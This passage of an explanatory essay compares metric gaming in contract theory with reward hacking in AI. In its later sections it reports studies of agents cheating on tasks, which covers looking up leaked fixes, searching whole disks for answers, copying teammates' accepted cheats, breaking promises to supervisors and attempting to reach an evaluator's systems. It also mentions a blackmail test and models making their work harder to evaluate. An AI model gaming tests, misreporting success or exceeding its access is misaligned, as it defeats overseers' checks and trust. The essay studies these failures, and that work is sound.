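### When changing the score is an improvement

The burden is easier to justify if the effort that raises a score also serves the score's purpose, as when a student prepares for an exam by learning the subject. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan (2019) ask when a score can lead people to improve rather than game it. Suppose a course grade combines an exam and coursework. An hour of study adds 2 marks to each. An hour of cramming adds 3 marks to the exam alone, and an hour of copying adds 3 to the coursework alone. Studying is the quickest way to a better grade as long as neither part has more than twice the weight of the other.

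If an hour of study added only 1 mark to each part, no choice of weights would make studying the best option, because cramming or copying would always raise the grade faster. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that if any reasonable rule can induce a given kind of effort, a linear rule can too.

It may be hard to tell whether a particular response is gaming. Björkegren and colleagues cite a survey in Kenya and Tanzania in which people listed the hope of a larger digital loan among their top five reasons for saving in a mobile money account. Some may only have moved money around to impress the lender, but others may have become better able to repay by building up savings. A lender who dismissed all of this saving as gaming would underrate the savers who had.

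## When do secrecy, audits, extra measures or human judgement help?

A smaller bonus or a flatter score makes gaming less rewarding, but it also weakens the incentive or discards information. A principal who wants to keep a strong incentive can instead try to make it harder to exploit. She can hide the formula, check claims, add or replace measures, rely on someone's judgement, or hire people who care about the goal, though agents adapt to all of these.

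### Tossing a coin over what counts

Students who don't know which topics will come up in an exam have a reason to study the whole syllabus. In *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018) trace this argument to Jeremy Bentham in 1830 and work out when it applies to pay.

Suppose the housing association needs a firm to look after both boilers and roofs. The firm finds one job easier, but the association doesn't know which. Each unit of the harder job takes 1.25 times as much effort as a unit of the easier one, and the firm's cost is half the square of its total effort. If the association pays £4 a unit for either job, the firm does 4 units of the easier job and none of the harder one.

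If the association knew which job was harder for the firm, it could fix this by paying more for that job. Letting the firm choose between two formulas doesn't solve the problem. A formula that pays enough for roofs to get a boiler specialist to work on them is even more attractive to a roofing specialist, who would choose it and work only on roofs. Ederer and colleagues prove that no menu of known linear formulas can get both kinds of firm to do both jobs.

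The association can instead promise £9 a unit for one job and nothing for the other, and toss a coin after the firm has done the work. A firm that did only the easier job would then have an even chance of earning nothing from it. If the firm dislikes risk, it protects itself by doing some of each. The gap between the two amounts of work is

ln(1.25) ÷ (9*r*),

where *r* is the firm's dislike of risk, as in the multitask model. If *r* is 0.05, the firm does about 2.1 units of the easier job and 1.6 of the harder one. If *r* is 0.01, it does 3.2 and 0.7. Below about 0.006, it ignores the harder job and the coin toss achieves nothing.

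The association has to compensate the firm for the extra risk. The coin toss costs the firm little, about £0.12 when *r* is 0.05, because the firm has spread its work. Errors in the measures cost it more, because the coin toss puts a high rate on just one count, while the known formula spreads pay over two counts whose errors partly cancel out. If the errors are independent, they cost the firm about 2.5 times as much as under the known formula. The association can reduce this cost by also paying something for the other job, but the firm will then neglect the harder job more.

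A known formula is better if the principal knows which task the agent prefers, if the agent has no preference or hardly minds risk, or if the principal cares too little about balance between the tasks. Ederer and colleagues show that when she does want balance, the coin toss is better if the agent's preference is slight, if he strongly dislikes risk and the measures are precise, or if the errors in the measures are tiny or move together. In extreme versions of these cases, she does almost as well as if she knew the agent's preference. These results cover only pay that is linear after the coin toss. A sufficiently complicated known formula could always do better, but Ederer and colleagues doubt that people would understand it.

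Here the coin toss is useless if the firm sees the result before it starts work, whereas the grower in the orchard had to see his randomly drawn share before he acted.

A secret formula is less secure than a future coin toss, because people can work out the formula. Hiding the formula made it more accurate in the Nairobi experiment, but a fraudster worked out one real lender's formula. Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, also warns that secrecy can undermine trust and that the law may require transparency.

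### Three checks that each catch half

Audits help against false claims. Suppose the association checks each closed ticket by phoning the tenant, looking at a photograph of the repair and asking for the parts invoice, and each check catches half of the false tickets. If the checks fail independently, a false ticket passes all three with probability 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125. For any number of independent checks, this probability is the product of their miss rates.

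Double booking breaks this calculation. When the firm records a real repair twice, the tenant remembers a repair, the photograph shows one and the invoice is genuine. Suppose a quarter of the false tickets are of this kind and pass every check, while each check catches two thirds of the others. Each check still catches half of all false tickets, but the chance of passing all three is now

0.25 + 0.75 × (⅓)³ = 0.28.

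More checks of the same kind could never bring this below 0.25. Once the firm notices which false tickets get through, it can use only double booking and get all its false tickets through.

Catching false claims deters the firm only if getting caught leaves it worse off than not claiming. If it merely forfeits the £40 for a ticket that fails a check, it loses nothing by trying. To deter it, the association would need to add a fine of about £6 when 12.5 per cent of false tickets pass, and about £15 when 28 per cent do. Limited liability may rule out even these fines.

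Su (2026), in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, multiplies the miss rates of the checks to derive a limit on gaming by AI assistants that work for the same user over long periods and report their own successes. According to the theorem, if a false claim passes all the checks with probability 0.125, at most 12.5 per cent of claimed successes can be false. But the proof limits only the chance that a given false claim escapes detection, not the share of claimed successes that are false.

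Suppose an assistant attempts 100 jobs, succeeds at 10 and claims success at all 100, because it loses only the payment when a check catches a false claim. About 11 of the 90 false claims pass the check, so more than half of the roughly 21 accepted claims are false. When an assistant claims success at every job, the theorem's limit holds only if it succeeds at 47 per cent or more of them.

Su's simulation suggests that the assistant's success rate at its tasks matters more than the number of checks. The full system reduced the share of false claims from 0.333 to 0.115. The share was 0.117 without the system's review of several metrics, and only 0.137 without any verification. Most of the improvement probably came from the simulated assistant succeeding at 81 per cent of its tasks instead of 54 per cent, which left it fewer failures to misreport. Su acknowledges that the theorem fails if the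 agent can influence which check it faces. Agents may also win over the checkers, as Chinese cities seem to have done by giving contracts to the firms that ran their pollution monitors.

### A second measure for a known trick

Extra measures can also remove the reward for gaming. In the multitask example where each unit of double booking adds 2 to the ticket count, the best bonus achieves a surplus of 0.1 out of a possible 0.5. Suppose the association also counts repeat tickets from the same address within a week, and each unit of double booking adds 1 to this count. It can then pay 1 per ticket and deduct 2 per repeat ticket. Double booking then earns the firm nothing, real repairs earn their full value, and the surplus rises to 0.5.

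Genuine repeat faults make the second count noisy, and a firm that dislikes risk will want compensation for the noise. If the firm's dislike of risk times the variance of this noise is 1, the association should pay only ⅓ per ticket and deduct ⅓ per repeat. The surplus is then about 0.17, still better than 0.1. The bigger weakness is that the firm can wait eight days before entering the second ticket. The extra measure works only against the trick its designer had in mind. Manheim therefore recommends "pre-gaming", in which designers imagine how people might exploit a metric before they introduce it.

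### Changing the measure before people learn it

An agent may have to experiment to find out how to game a measure. In *Learning to Game the System*, Li, Mukherjee and Vasconcelos (2020) study a worker with two tasks and a performance measure that mainly tracks one of them. At first, neither the worker nor his employer knows which one. If he skips a task and nobody notices, he saves effort and learns which task he can safely skip next time.

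Suppose the worker earns 16 a period. He would need 10 to make up for the effort of doing both tasks and 2 for doing one. He loses his job if the employer catches him skipping a task, and he values next period's money at three quarters of this period's. If he skips a task at random, he avoids being caught 40 per cent of the time. Once he knows which task the measure tracks, that rises to 80 per cent. Honest work is worth 24 to him over the whole job and cheating is worth 24.5, so he cheats.

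Now suppose there is a 10 per cent chance each period that the employer will switch to a new measure, which is equally likely to track either task. Because what the worker has learned may soon be useless, the value of cheating falls to 23.8. He therefore works honestly, and the measures the employer replaces have not been gamed.

In the model, replacing the measure is useful only when the future matters moderately to both sides. If it matters a lot, the worker's fear of losing the job is enough to keep him honest, and if it matters very little, nothing prevents cheating. The best policy is to keep the chance of replacing the measure constant, because an employer who changed it often at first and then stopped would deter cheating early on but encourage it later.

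The best time to replace a measure can be different if workers learn its weaknesses by using it. For a restricted class of contracts, Li and colleagues find that the employer may do best to replace the measure after a set time, even though some workers will game it towards the end of that time. They compare this to the US Department of Labor, which kept changing the date for recording trainees' employment as job-training centres learned to exploit each rule. General Electric, by contrast, overhauled its evaluation system from time to time without waiting for people to game it.

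A new measure helps only if its weaknesses differ from those of the old one. For example, an association that switched from monthly to weekly ticket counts would still pay for double bookings.

### A bonus no court can enforce

A supervisor can often see what a measure misses. Lincoln Electric, a maker of welding equipment, paid workers piece rates, but about half of a typical worker's pay was a bonus based on managers' judgement of qualities such as cooperation and dependability (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 1993, working paper). The published article, *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 1994), explains how a firm should combine the two kinds of pay when no court can enforce the bonus.

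An employer can save money by calling good work bad. Suppose a worker may produce a success worth £100,000 in a given year, and both sides can recognise a success. A bonus of £100,000 per success leads him to put in the ideal effort, which costs him the equivalent of £25,000 and succeeds half the time. The surplus is £25,000 a year, and the firm collects it by adjusting his salary, which can be negative in this model.

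After a success, the firm could refuse to pay the bonus and save 100. Workers would never trust its judgement again, so it would have to rely on an objective measure. If this measure produced a surplus of only 6.25 a year, the firm would lose 18.75 a year by cheating. At an interest rate of 10 per cent, that loss has a present value of 187.5, which is more than the 100 saved, so the firm pays the bonus.

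Now suppose the objective measure is much better and would produce a surplus of 20.8 by itself. The firm would then lose only 4.2 a year, worth about 42, by refusing to pay, so it would break its promise. A smaller bonus would be no more credible, because it would also add less to the surplus. Workers foresee this and ignore any promise of a subjective bonus. The better measure therefore reduces the surplus from 25 to 20.8.

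Better measurement can also give a firm more reason to keep its word. Baker and colleagues show that a firm may be able to make a profit only by combining pay based on measured performance with pay based on judgement. A more accurate measure then makes the relationship with the worker more valuable, so the firm has more to lose by breaking its word.

This theory covers dishonest employers but not favouritism, which Baker and colleagues leave for later work. Some firms promise a fixed bonus pool and let supervisors decide only how to divide it, so the firm saves nothing by underrating people. A supervisor can still give more to her friends. Employees also adapt to being judged. Li and colleagues recount that General Electric's peer reviews distinguished good managers from bad ones for a few years, until employees learned to arrange good ratings for everyone.

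In a Pakistani experiment, pay based on judgement nevertheless compared well with pay based on objective measures. Andrabi and Brown (2022), in *Subjective versus Objective Incentives and Teacher Productivity*, randomly assigned different pay schemes to 234 private schools for 18 months. Under the subjective scheme, a supervisor, usually the principal or vice principal, rated each teacher's efforts from 0 to 100 and gave a short justification. Teachers' attendance rose under this scheme. Under objective pay, the quality of teaching fell and pupils did worse on outcomes other than test scores. These supervisors could watch their teachers, whereas the housing association sees mainly closed tickets, so its judgement of a repair firm would probably be much less reliable.

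### Hiring someone who cares about the neglected task

Another kind of judgement is choosing an agent for his preferences. Chaigneau and colleagues propose hiring a manager who leans towards social impact to offset a strong profit bonus. If a board wants 60 per cent of the budget to go on profit and the rest on social impact, and the bonus shifts 10 percentage points of spending towards profit, it should hire someone who would naturally split the budget equally between the two.

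In a market with many firms, those that measure impact worst hire the managers who care most about it. Up to a point, these managers also earn more than less committed ones. But a board can't observe preferences directly, so hiring for commitment replaces one proxy with another. Candidates can influence how committed they seem through donations, volunteering and their decisions in earlier jobs. Chaigneau and colleagues find that candidates sometimes exaggerate how much they differ from one another and sometimes play it down, depending on which preferences the market rewards. If a firm later learns to measure impact well, it also no longer needs a manager who is biased towards it.

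### What the principal has to know

The remedies differ most in the information they demand:

| Remedy | What the principal needs to know | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| Coin toss over what counts | That the agent has a preference between tasks and dislikes risk, but not which task he prefers | The agent learns the result before he acts |
| Several checks | How often the checks miss the same false claims | The agent learns what they all miss |
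| An extra measure | What a particular trick looks like in the data | A trick that avoids both measures |
| Replacing the measure | How quickly agents learn, and which other measures have different weaknesses | The new measure has the same weakness |
| Subjective bonus | Good work when she sees it | The agent doesn't trust her, or the supervisor has favourites |
| Selection | What candidates really care about | Candidates imitate the preferences she wants |

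The coin toss requires the least knowledge about the agent, but the principal must already have a measure for every task she cares about. The toss would not deter double booking, which raises the count whichever job the coin picks. Extra measures are the best response to a trick that the principal understands, and replacing the measure can help with one that agents are still learning.

If the association has never thought of double booking, its best chance of catching it is to check directly for what it wants, which is sound repairs. A surveyor could inspect the work behind a random sample of closed tickets. She wouldn't need a list of tricks, as long as she could recognise a sound repair and tell when two tickets were for the same one. The association would have to pay for her visits and make sure the repair firm never became her client.

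## Is reward hacking by AI systems the same problem?

Reward hacking shares gaming's measurement problem, but only part of its incentive problem. In both, a score rises while the goal behind it suffers. The repair firm double-books because the housing association will pay for the extra tickets, but a learning system is not paid. Its reward is a number that the training method uses to change the system.

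In *reinforcement learning*, designers score a system's attempts at tasks and adjust the system to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. OpenAI once rewarded a system for the points it scored in a boat-racing video game. The system learned to circle the targets that earned points and never finished the race.

### The designer as principal

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, set out the comparison with contracts. It works like this for the boat race:

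| Contract theory | Training | Boat race |
|---|---|---|
| Principal | Designer | OpenAI |
| Agent | Trained system | The system steering the boat |
| Goal | What the designer wants | Finishing the race |
| Payment for a proxy | Reward | Points |
| Unknown actions | Strategies the designer did not foresee | Circling the targets |

Economists call a contract incomplete if it doesn't cover every situation that matters. Nearly all contracts are incomplete, because people can't think of everything, drafting costs money and courts can't verify some facts. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that rewards have gaps for similar reasons. Designers also overlook cases and run out of time, and nobody knows how to score some of the things they care about. They conclude that misspecified rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

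They also apply the lesson of multitask theory to AI. It is easy to reward a self-driving car for arriving quickly but hard to reward it for accommodating other drivers. The designer may therefore have to weaken the reward for speed, just as a school may do better with weaker bonuses for test results.

Law and custom fill gaps in human contracts, but not in an AI system's reward. Suppose a mover earns a fixed sum for each box she carries across a room, and there is a vase in her way. She walks around it, although her contract doesn't mention vases, because if she broke it she would expect to pay for the damage, lose work or feel ashamed. A robot that learned to carry boxes in an empty room has no such reason to avoid the vase. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution will need AI systems that can fill gaps in their instructions from law and custom, as people do.

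### No wage bill, and no purchase

The orchard owner offered the grower half the crop because a larger share would have left her with less. The designer of an AI system gives up nothing by rewarding it, so if she could measure the whole value of the output, she would reward all of it. Carroll's theorem is therefore of little use to her, because it shows how to share output that the principal can measure, and her difficulty is with output she can't measure.

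Rewards that cost nothing do help when the measure is a proxy. When each unit of the valuer's estimate might be worth only 0.25, the orchard owner was guaranteed nothing after paying the grower. If his pay cost her nothing, she could raise it until his own costs hardly mattered. She could then count on almost 25 from the careful method's estimate of 100, but she would still need to know that no trick could push the value of a unit below 0.25.

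The trained system also has no outside option. A repair firm can turn down a contract that pays too little, so the association has to offer enough for the firm to accept. A designer doesn't need her system's agreement, and she can give it negative rewards, which limited liability would rule out for a firm.

A more basic difference is that a reward in training doesn't induce effort the way pay does. Alex Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* describes reward as a reinforcer, which strengthens whatever produced it. If a designer presses a reward button each time a robot puts away some rubbish, she strengthens the robot's habits of spotting and picking up rubbish, but the robot won't necessarily try to get hold of the button. Turner points out that evolution selected animals for reproductive fitness, yet animals don't pursue fitness as such. A commenter on the essay agrees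 that trained systems are probably not pure optimisers, but replies that the usual training methods search for behaviour that earns a lot of reward.

Carroll's guarantee depends on the grower always earning at least as much as careful pruning would earn him. It may not hold for a trained system, which may earn less than its best strategy would because it may never have tried that strategy during training.

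The designer also has much better data than most principals have. The fund investor would have needed 625 years of results to measure an average profit precisely, but the designer can run 625 copies of the same system. She can give the system opportunities to cheat, change one sentence of the instructions and compare the results. She may also be able to examine how the system works internally.

### When can a proxy reward be hacked?

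Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. A *policy* is a rule for how the system acts in each situation, and *J* is the average total reward that a policy earns. A proxy is *hackable* if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

*J*(π) < *J*(π′) under the proxy, but *J*(π) > *J*(π′) under the true reward.

In other words, switching from π to π′ raises the score and makes things worse.

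Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important to its owner. If she rewards it only for the attic, the proxy is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning both other rooms. If she rewards it for the attic and the bedroom, and the robot cleans each room either fully or not at all, the proxy is safe because leaving out the kitchen never reverses the order of two policies.

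The second proxy stops being safe if the robot can act at random. Suppose one robot cleans only the attic, nine days out of ten, and another cleans only the kitchen, every day. The first scores 0.9 on the proxy and the second scores 0, but the owner gets 0.9 clean rooms a day on average from the first and one from the second.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this is a general problem. If the system can use any policy, including random ones, a non-constant proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does. The same holds if the system is limited to policies that do nearly as well as possible on the proxy. The proof relies on average reward being linear in how often the system takes each action in each situation. Two linear functions that point in even slightly different directions will disagree about whether some small change is an improvement. If the set of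 policies is finite, however, there is always some unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward.

The result resembles the multitask model, where any angle between the arrows *f* and *g* leaves room for gaming. But a bonus could still be worth paying at any angle below 90°, and a hackable reward can likewise be worth using. Skalse and colleagues accept that their definition is arguably too strict, because a proxy counts as hackable even if it differs from the true reward only in giving a low score to a very good policy, which training is unlikely to find. They also stress that a hackable proxy won't necessarily lead to hacking.

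*Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the definition too restrictive and argues that a better one should cover only reasonable proxies and set a threshold for the true reward. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) states the resulting definition formally. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under some reference policy, such as the system's behaviour before training. Such a proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the reference policy.

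This is closer to how a contract theorist would compare the repair firm's flat retainer with a full-strength bonus on its ticket count.

### Do unmeasured qualities have to suffer?

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the multitask model to trained systems and argue that reward hacking is unavoidable. They assume that a system's output has several qualities, that the evaluation covers only some of them, that the system responds to the evaluation, and that its total effort is limited. They then assume that the system behaves as if it maximised a weighted sum of all the qualities, with these weights:

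- for an evaluated quality, λ × its weight in the reward + (1 − λ) × its true value to the designer;
- for an unevaluated quality, (1 − λ) × its true value to the designer.

The number λ, between 0 and 1, measures how much the system's behaviour depends on the evaluation rather than on values it has already absorbed from its designer. More effort improves each quality, but each additional unit of effort improves it less.

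Suppose a coding system has 100 units of effort to divide between passing tests and writing readable code. The designer gives each a weight of 1, and the quality of each equals the square root of the effort spent on it. She evaluates only the tests, with a reward weight of 1, and λ is ½. The system's weights are then 1 for the tests and ½ for readability. It spends 80 units on tests and 20 on readability, although the designer would prefer 50 on each, and she loses about 5 per cent of the attainable value.

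The proof generalises this example. Unevaluated qualities always have the lowest weights relative to their true value, so a system with a fixed budget moves effort away from them.

Wang and Huang call the ratio of the system's weight to the true value the *distortion index*. In the example, it is 1 for tests and ½ for readability. Designers can often calculate the reward weights from the software that computes the reward, so they could use the index to predict problems before release. For instance, if human raters give too much credit to agreeable answers, agreeableness will have a high index, and the system will flatter its users.

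The index is useful for comparing qualities that the designer values equally, but Wang and Huang read too much into whether it is above or below 1. They claim that a quality with an index below 1 gets too little effort. If the reward weight on tests in the example falls to 0.8, the index for tests is 0.9, yet the system still spends about 76 units on them. A quality with an index above 1 can also get too little effort if other qualities have a much higher index.

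A bigger problem is that the conclusions depend heavily on the assumed objective. The 1 − λ term already gives every quality the right relative weight, and the system always spends its whole budget. Without evaluation, the system therefore does exactly what the designer wants, so evaluation can only make things worse. In contract theory, by contrast, the reason to measure performance is that a firm may do too little work without a bonus.

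More coverage therefore doesn't always mean less distortion. Suppose there are ten qualities, with the other numbers as before:

| Qualities evaluated | Value lost |
|---|---|
| 9 | 1.2% |
| 5 | 5.1% |
| 3 | 5.7% |
| 1 | 3.5% |
| 0 | 0% |

The number of separate scores may also matter less than Wang and Huang suggest. They argue that a single overall score is the worst case, because it compresses everything into one number. But if that number were a correctly weighted sum of all the qualities, a system that maximised it would do exactly what the designer wanted.

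### More tools, fewer checks

Wang and Huang's second main result concerns systems that use tools such as search engines and code editors. They assume that each tool adds at least one quality to check, and that a fixed fraction of the pairs of tools adds another, because tools can interact badly. If each tool and each pair adds exactly one quality, 10 tools give 55 qualities and 100 tools give 5,050. A team that runs five checks per tool covers 91 per cent of the qualities with 10 tools and 10 per cent with 100 tools. As tools are added, coverage falls towards zero unless the number of checks grows as fast as the square of the number of tools.

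The counting is correct, given the assumption about pairs. Wang and Huang also claim that hacking therefore gets worse without limit, but that step relies on distortion rising as coverage falls, which they haven't proved and which the table contradicts. Suppose the designer evaluates one quality out of 100. She loses 0.5 per cent of the value if the reward weight is 1, but 80 per cent if it is 100, which equals the value of all the qualities together. Whether the claim holds therefore depends on how much weight the reward puts on the few qualities it measures. Wang and Huang propose a fair test, which is to give the same model more tools and see whether the unevaluated qualities get worse.

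Wang and Huang also offer two conjectures. The first is that above some level of capability, a system will spend effort on making its work harder to evaluate, in addition to shifting effort between qualities. The second is that a more capable system may leave the designer worse off over some range of capability. Both need the additional assumption that evaluation never becomes more effective as the system improves. The argument for the first also has a gap, because Wang and Huang haven't shown in general that the net benefit of undermining the evaluation rises steadily with capability.

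### How often do current systems cheat?

Alexander Pan and colleagues (2022) provided early evidence on capability. They wrote faulty rewards for nine simulated settings, and according to Skalse and colleagues, optimising these rewards led to reward hacking in five. Sometimes the true reward rose at first and then suddenly collapsed while the proxy kept rising.

More recent studies test language models that work as agents, running commands and editing files to carry out tasks. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave nine such agents difficult assignments with a planted opportunity to cheat. In one, an agent has to design a protein so that a manager can assess its abilities, and a leftover log shows where a colleague's designs are. In the software task, the agent has to fix a bug in a program whose stored history contains the official fix, and looking for that fix counts as cheating.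 The overall cheating rate is an average across ten categories.

| Agent | Overall cheating rate | Software engineering |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 11% | 0% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 (Meta) | 39% | 50% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | 46% | 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 47% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 70% | 53% |
| GPT-6 Sol (OpenAI) | 72% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (DeepSeek) | 75% | 68% |
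| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 75% | 5% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 78% | 15% |

These rates apply when the temptation to cheat is easy to find, so they don't measure how often the agents cheat in ordinary use. They also depend on the software around the model. Muse Spark 1.3's average rate, excluding one category, rose from 42 to 97 per cent when Phan and colleagues replaced Meta's software with a general-purpose alternative.

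Most of the assignments don't forbid cheating explicitly but rely on an implied term, like the one that requires a remover to walk around a vase. Adding a reminder such as "Don't cheat!" often reduced cheating a lot but didn't end it. Failure to work out the implied term doesn't explain every case. In the protein task, Claude Opus 5 wrote that it shouldn't look at the colleague's designs, because presenting them as its own would misrepresent its abilities, and then opened the file in its next step. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield wanted systems that could work out implied terms, but a system with that ability may still break them.

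*Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) tested whether coding models would try to cheat when cheating could not succeed. Gui cut off the internet and deleted all later versions of the code, then gave the models 20 hard tasks from three large software projects, with three runs per task. Nearly every model still searched for the answer. The models typically tried to solve the task honestly first. When they got stuck, they searched the project's history, then its raw storage, and finally the whole disk. They rarely searched for answers on easy problems.

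Gui thinks the models learned this shortcut in training environments that leaked answers. That is plausible, but a model that didn't know he had removed the answers might search for them even if it hadn't learned to do so in training. Some of the searches may also have been legitimate. Gui counts queries about installed packages as the most serious kind of cheating, but one of the tasks was to repair a package's dependencies.

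The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that every model it examined tried to cheat in its cybersecurity tests, according to its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026). The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that AISI examined five models and that GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1 per cent of its runs. In one test, which a configuration error had made impossible to solve, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own systems.

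AISI saw no clear relationship between capability and cheating, and thinks the details of training matter more. Phan and colleagues found that two older models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, cheated less than three newer ones on the same tasks. The older models found fewer of the planted clues and made less use of those they did find. Greater capability may therefore create more opportunities to cheat, while training affects how often a model takes them. Neither study tests Wang and Huang's conjecture about systems that undermine their own evaluation.

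A designer can question her system more freely than an employer can question a firm, but the answers may not help much. When AISI asked models about their cheating, the models described it as wrong less than half the time. Researchers therefore often use another AI model to read the record of what a system did. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) cites this practice as a sign that measurement is still underdeveloped. AISI treats its figures as lower bounds because its automated monitor may miss some cases.

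### Responding to a stated rule

An AI system can cheat because of what it reads about its task, or because earlier training made cheating a habit. Only the first cause resembles an agent responding to a contract. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied the first cause in 17 experiments on released models, with no further training, so any change in behaviour had to come from what the models read.

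Each agent received a programming problem in which one visible test expected a wrong answer, so correct code would fail it. Agents had instructions not to write code to suit particular tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, which cheated in 7 per cent of cases when it worked alone.

When Vaid told lone agents, in one sentence, that a submission counted as accepted if it passed the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated. Without that sentence, only 4 of 68 agents cheated in a team whose record of past work was still empty. Acceptance brought the agents no payment, but they responded to the stated criterion much as a firm responds to a new bonus.

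Seeing a teammate cheat had an even stronger effect. In teams that shared a record of their work, 94 per cent of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work. Copying fell from 96 to 68 per cent when agents also saw a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them cheated too. Approval therefore doesn't fully explain the copying. Agents can also learn from a visible cheat how to pass a test that honest code can't pass.

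The effect varied between models and tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. In networks of 256 agents, cheating spread between neighbours on one problem, but none of 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem.

The cheating also seems to have depended on what the agents could still read. Within a single conversation, 70 per cent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem, compared with 32 per cent of those that hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 per cent.

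### Habits from an earlier reward

Training can leave a more lasting effect. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, on 103 coding problems with faulty tests and instructions that hinted at ways to cheat. The models that learned to cheat ended up doing so almost every time. They also behaved worse in tests unrelated to coding, such as one where a model could blackmail someone to stop the installation of a monitoring system. Models trained on a version of the problems they couldn't exploit showed much less of this.

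Jose and Stastny then repeated the training with the same reward but told the models in the instructions that cheating was acceptable in this case. The models still learned to cheat, but elsewhere they behaved about as well as models that had never learned to. The contract models have no counterpart to this result. In them, a payment rule affects an agent only through what it pays for each outcome, so two agents with the same options and pay would act alike afterwards. What an AI system learns from a reward also depends on how the task describes the rewarded behaviour. The result may not hold for every model, since another group found no measurable benefit from such statements in other models.

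The distinction between habits and responses isn't absolute, because training can also make a system more responsive to incentives. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) distinguish a narrow habit, such as always skipping difficult tests, from *reward-seeking*, in which a system acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. They trained two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy's documents implied that graders reward a certain coding style while users or developers prefer the opposite, and the other copy's implied the reverse. If each copy writes code in the style it was trained to believe graders reward, the model is reward-seeking.

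They applied this test to successive versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without any safety training. The gap in favour of the grader tended to grow as training went on, while gaps between other authorities, such as users and developers, stayed near zero. In later versions, whether the model broke a promise to its supervisor to finish a task also depended much more on whether the documents said that graders reward honesty or completion at any cost.

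A reward-seeking system is the closest match to the agent of contract theory, because it responds to the rule it believes is in force. Højmark and colleagues don't establish whether such a system values reward for its own sake or as a means to something else, so their results don't refute Turner. A reward-seeking system should change its behaviour once it believes that the grader has changed, just as the repair firm loses its reason to double-book if its bonus ends. But a system with a narrow habit of skipping difficult tests may go on skipping them after its designer has fixed the reward, until further training removes the habit.

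## What limits the damage when a learning system optimises a wrong reward?

The damage from a wrong reward depends on what the reward's errors are like at the highest scores and on how far training moves the system from behaviour its designer already trusts. Designers seldom know much about the errors at those scores, so most safeguards limit how far the system moves.

### Errors at the highest scores

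Suppose a language model writes many answers to a question, and we keep the ones with the highest reward scores. Each score is the answer's true quality plus an error. When we scored repair firms this way, true quality and error were both normally distributed, and a higher score always meant a better firm on average. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) show in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that whether this holds depends on the error's *tail*, or how quickly larger errors become rarer.

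Say the answers' quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the error is independent of quality, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The correlation between score and quality is then 0.94, whatever the shape of the error. This table gives the average quality of the selected answers for three shapes:

| Answers selected | Normal error | Exponential error | Power-law error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
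| Best 1 in 10 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Best 1 in 100 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Best 1 in 1,000 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| Best 1 in 10,000 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Best 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.52 |

A mild test that keeps one answer in ten would hardly distinguish the three rewards. Under harder selection, normal errors do little harm, because large ones are so rare that a very high score still requires a good answer. With exponential errors, the chance of a further 0.1 is the same however large the error already is, so once the score threshold is above 1, raising it further doesn't improve the selected answers. With the power law, an error twice as large is only eight times rarer, so the top scores come from enormous errors. Whether the answer itself adds 0.2 or 0.9 hardly affects such a score, and the selected answers are little better than a random draw.

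El-Mhamdi and Hoang call the plateau a weak Goodhart's law and the decline a strong one. They also find that when the goal has a heavier tail than the error, the highest scores become an excellent guide to the goal.

### Errors that favour bad answers

Selecting answers by score can do worse than picking at random if large errors in the score tend to go with bad answers. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) gives an example in which quality averages 1 and can't fall below 0, and large errors are more likely at lower quality. With one choice of parameters, answers scoring above 20 have an average quality of about 0.0025. Average quality falls faster as the cutoff rises if the error has a lighter tail, because a large error is then even stronger evidence of a bad answer.

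El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which quality falls without limit, even though the reward's error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of quality. Only the tail of the error distribution differs, and it is heaviest for the worst answers. A designer who checked only that the reward was unbiased and equally precise for good and bad answers would therefore miss the problem.

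Dependence matters less if goal and error are jointly normal. For high thresholds, Majka and El-Mhamdi show that the average goal is close to

threshold × (variance of goal + covariance) ÷ variance of proxy,

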